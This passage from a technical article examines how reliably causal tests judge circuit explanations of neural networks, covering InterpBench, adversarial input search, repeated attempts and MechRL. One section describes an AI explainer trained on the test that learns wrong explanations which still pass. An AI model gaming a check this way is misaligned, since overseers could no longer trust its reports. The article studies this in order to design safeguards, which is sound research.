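Correct explanations of *InterpBench* networks do well on interchange interventions because the researchers trained the networks to pass them. A tester therefore couldn't use a low false-fail rate on these networks to predict the rate on a network without such training. The networks are also small, and each performs only one task. A language model uses the same components for many tasks and may have backup components, which the later *InterpBench* training discourages.

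Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues compared the effects of replacing components in GPT-2 small and in their 16 main *InterpBench* networks. In 11 of the 16, replacing any circuit component changed the output essentially every time, while replacing a component outside the circuit almost never did. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, replacing a component changed the output only 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. A test that easily separates the two groups in *InterpBench* could therefore make more errors in GPT-2.

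Geng and colleagues compared circuits from four search algorithms and found higher error rates in language models than on *InterpBench*. With resampling, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 18.0% of pairs on the language-model tasks and 8.7% on *InterpBench*. The rates were 27.6% and 12.0% with means, and 41.2% and 28.9% with zeros. The networks, tasks and circuits all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to ordinary training alone.

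Published circuits make the test more realistic, but they are less reliable as ground truth. In Geng and colleagues' test, the published circuit for Python documentation matched the full network's answers only 34% of the time, and three of the four algorithms found circuits that did better on average. A test that rejects the published circuit may therefore be correct.

Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". A test that accepts many wrong explanations of these simple networks is unlikely to do better on a language model. A low error rate on compiled models is weaker evidence that the test will work on language models, because compiled models may lack the conditions that cause errors there.

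### Searching for the worst inputs

Another way to check a test is to look for inputs on which a circuit that passed goes badly wrong. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, did this for three published circuits. For each one, they combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, ran the circuit on all million pairs with resampling, and measured the KL divergence from the full network:

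| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The averages are already high, perhaps partly because a corrupted prompt could differ from the clean one in every detail, including the place and the object, whereas earlier tests changed only the names. This makes the test harder than the one the indirect-object circuit originally passed.

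The worst pairs suggest what the explanations leave out. For the indirect-object circuit, many involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that romantic objects activate parts of the network outside the circuit. For Python documentation, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompt didn't contain it. The year circuit failed more predictably, on pairs that combined a late starting year, which allows few endings, with a corrupted prompt that allows almost any. Even on these pairs, its most likely answer always matched the full network's.

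The researchers also worked out how many samples a tester needs to put a limit on rare failures. The tester sorts *n* independent results and takes the one at position ⌈(*q* + ε)*n*⌉ as an upper limit for the true *q*-th percentile, where ε is a small safety margin. The chance that this limit is high enough is

*F*(⌈(*q* + ε)*n*⌉ − 1; *n*, *q*),

where *F* is the cumulative binomial distribution. Using the sample's 99.5th percentile to limit the true 99th with 99% confidence takes 1,736 samples. The million pairs reuse the same 2,000 prompts, so they aren't independent, and the researchers suggest treating them as only 1,000 samples. Nor does the formula limit the single worst case. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso sampled at random, so an adversary who actively searched for failures might find worse ones.

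Prompts that the network gets wrong are another useful source of difficult inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) recommends testing whether a circuit reproduces the network's errors, since a circuit that answers these prompts correctly may have missed whatever determined the network's output.

### Counting attempts

An error rate for one attempt doesn't apply to an explainer that can keep trying. If a wrong explanation has an independent 10% chance of passing and the explainer gets three tries, the chance that at least one wrong explanation passes is

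1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

Suppose 100 explainers each give a correct explanation, and another 100 can give only wrong ones. The test passes 95 of the correct explanations and has a 10% chance of passing a wrong one on each try. If the second group gets one try each, about 90% of the explanations that pass are correct. If they get three independent tries each, that share falls to 78%. To keep the overall chance of a false pass at 10% across three tries, the tester would have to lower the chance on each try to about 3.5%.

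Real attempts are rarely independent. An explainer that repeats the same idea in different words may fail every time, which makes the risk lower than 27%. An explainer that learns from each failure can raise the risk. In HyVE, for example, seeing its refuted hypotheses can help the agent find the right explanation, but it also shows the agent what kinds of claims fail. The reader needs to know how many attempts there were, including those that crashed or that the explainer abandoned.

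Checking the score repeatedly during a single test causes a similar problem, because a tester who stops as soon as the score reaches the pass mark will pass some circuits that reached it by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals that remain valid however often the tester checks, even if the tester adds interventions where failure seems likely. Asiaee applied them to indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small and found that the data didn't support some apparent differences between methods. An interval for one explanation doesn't correct for trying several, so the tester still has to count how many were tried.

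### Explainers trained on the test

If training rewards an AI explainer for passing the test, the false-pass rate measured beforehand stops applying. Suppose an explainer writes 50 correct explanations, all of which pass, and 50 wrong ones, of which 10 pass. The false-pass rate is 20%. Training then removes every kind of explanation that fails and leaves the rest in the same proportions. The explainer is now correct 83% of the time, but all of its wrong explanations pass, so the test can no longer distinguish them from the correct ones. If wrong explanations that pass are easier to write than correct ones, further training could also make them more common.

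Researchers have already trained a system on a causal test, although it finds circuits and doesn't describe them. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, to train an agent that removes connections from GPT-2 small. The reward comes from changes in

Φ = *w*(1 − *k*/*K*) − λ max(0, τ − *f*),

where *k* is the number of connections left out of *K* = 3,000 candidates, *f* is the circuit's faithfulness and τ is the target. The constants *w* and λ set the weight of each part. The agent gains by making the circuit smaller, but pays a large penalty if faithfulness falls below the target. After training on 12 tasks, it found circuits for seven new ones. Khadka ran the agent 16 times for each task and kept the best circuit. If each run had an independent 10% chance of a false pass, at least one of the 16 would pass 81% of the time.

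Khadka recognised that the agent could earn a high reward with a circuit that didn't reflect the real mechanism, so he added checks that weren't part of the reward. Ablating the circuits destroyed the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size were unfaithful. For the six new tasks where earlier researchers had named the important components, the circuits contained all or nearly all of them. The last check is easier to pass than it seems, because these circuits had between 480 and 1,175 connections and could include a large share of the network's 156 heads and MLP layers.

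An explainer that writes descriptions should likewise face some tests that played no part in its training. The tester can choose these interventions at random after the explainer has submitted its explanation. For the fraction model, the tester might draw new inputs and pick which position to patch, so that the explainer can't fit its description to a few known cases. If the explainer learns the result and tries again, the tester needs new interventions, because the result gives the explainer information about the test.

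Someone other than the explainer should also design the interventions. A separate copy of the same AI model is a weaker safeguard because both copies may miss the same rival explanation.

Researchers have tried parts of these safeguards. The steps in the last column are proposals:

| Safeguard | What researchers have tried | Further step |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | *MIB* keeps private prompts, and Khadka used checks outside the reward | Choose interventions after the explainer submits |
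| Independent tests | Bai and colleagues' evaluator reran other researchers' code | Have another party design the interventions |
| Counting attempts | HyVE limits each component to three rounds | Make the pass mark stricter for each extra attempt |
| Reporting failures | Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed experiments visible | Reject submissions without a complete log |
| Planted mistakes | Geng and colleagues altered lists of circuit parts | Alter the descriptions of what the parts do |

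A tester could start with Khan and colleagues' correct descriptions of the *InterpBench* components and change the role each description gives its component. The tester could then run causal scrubbing and interchange interventions on both versions and publish each test's false-pass and false-fail rates.
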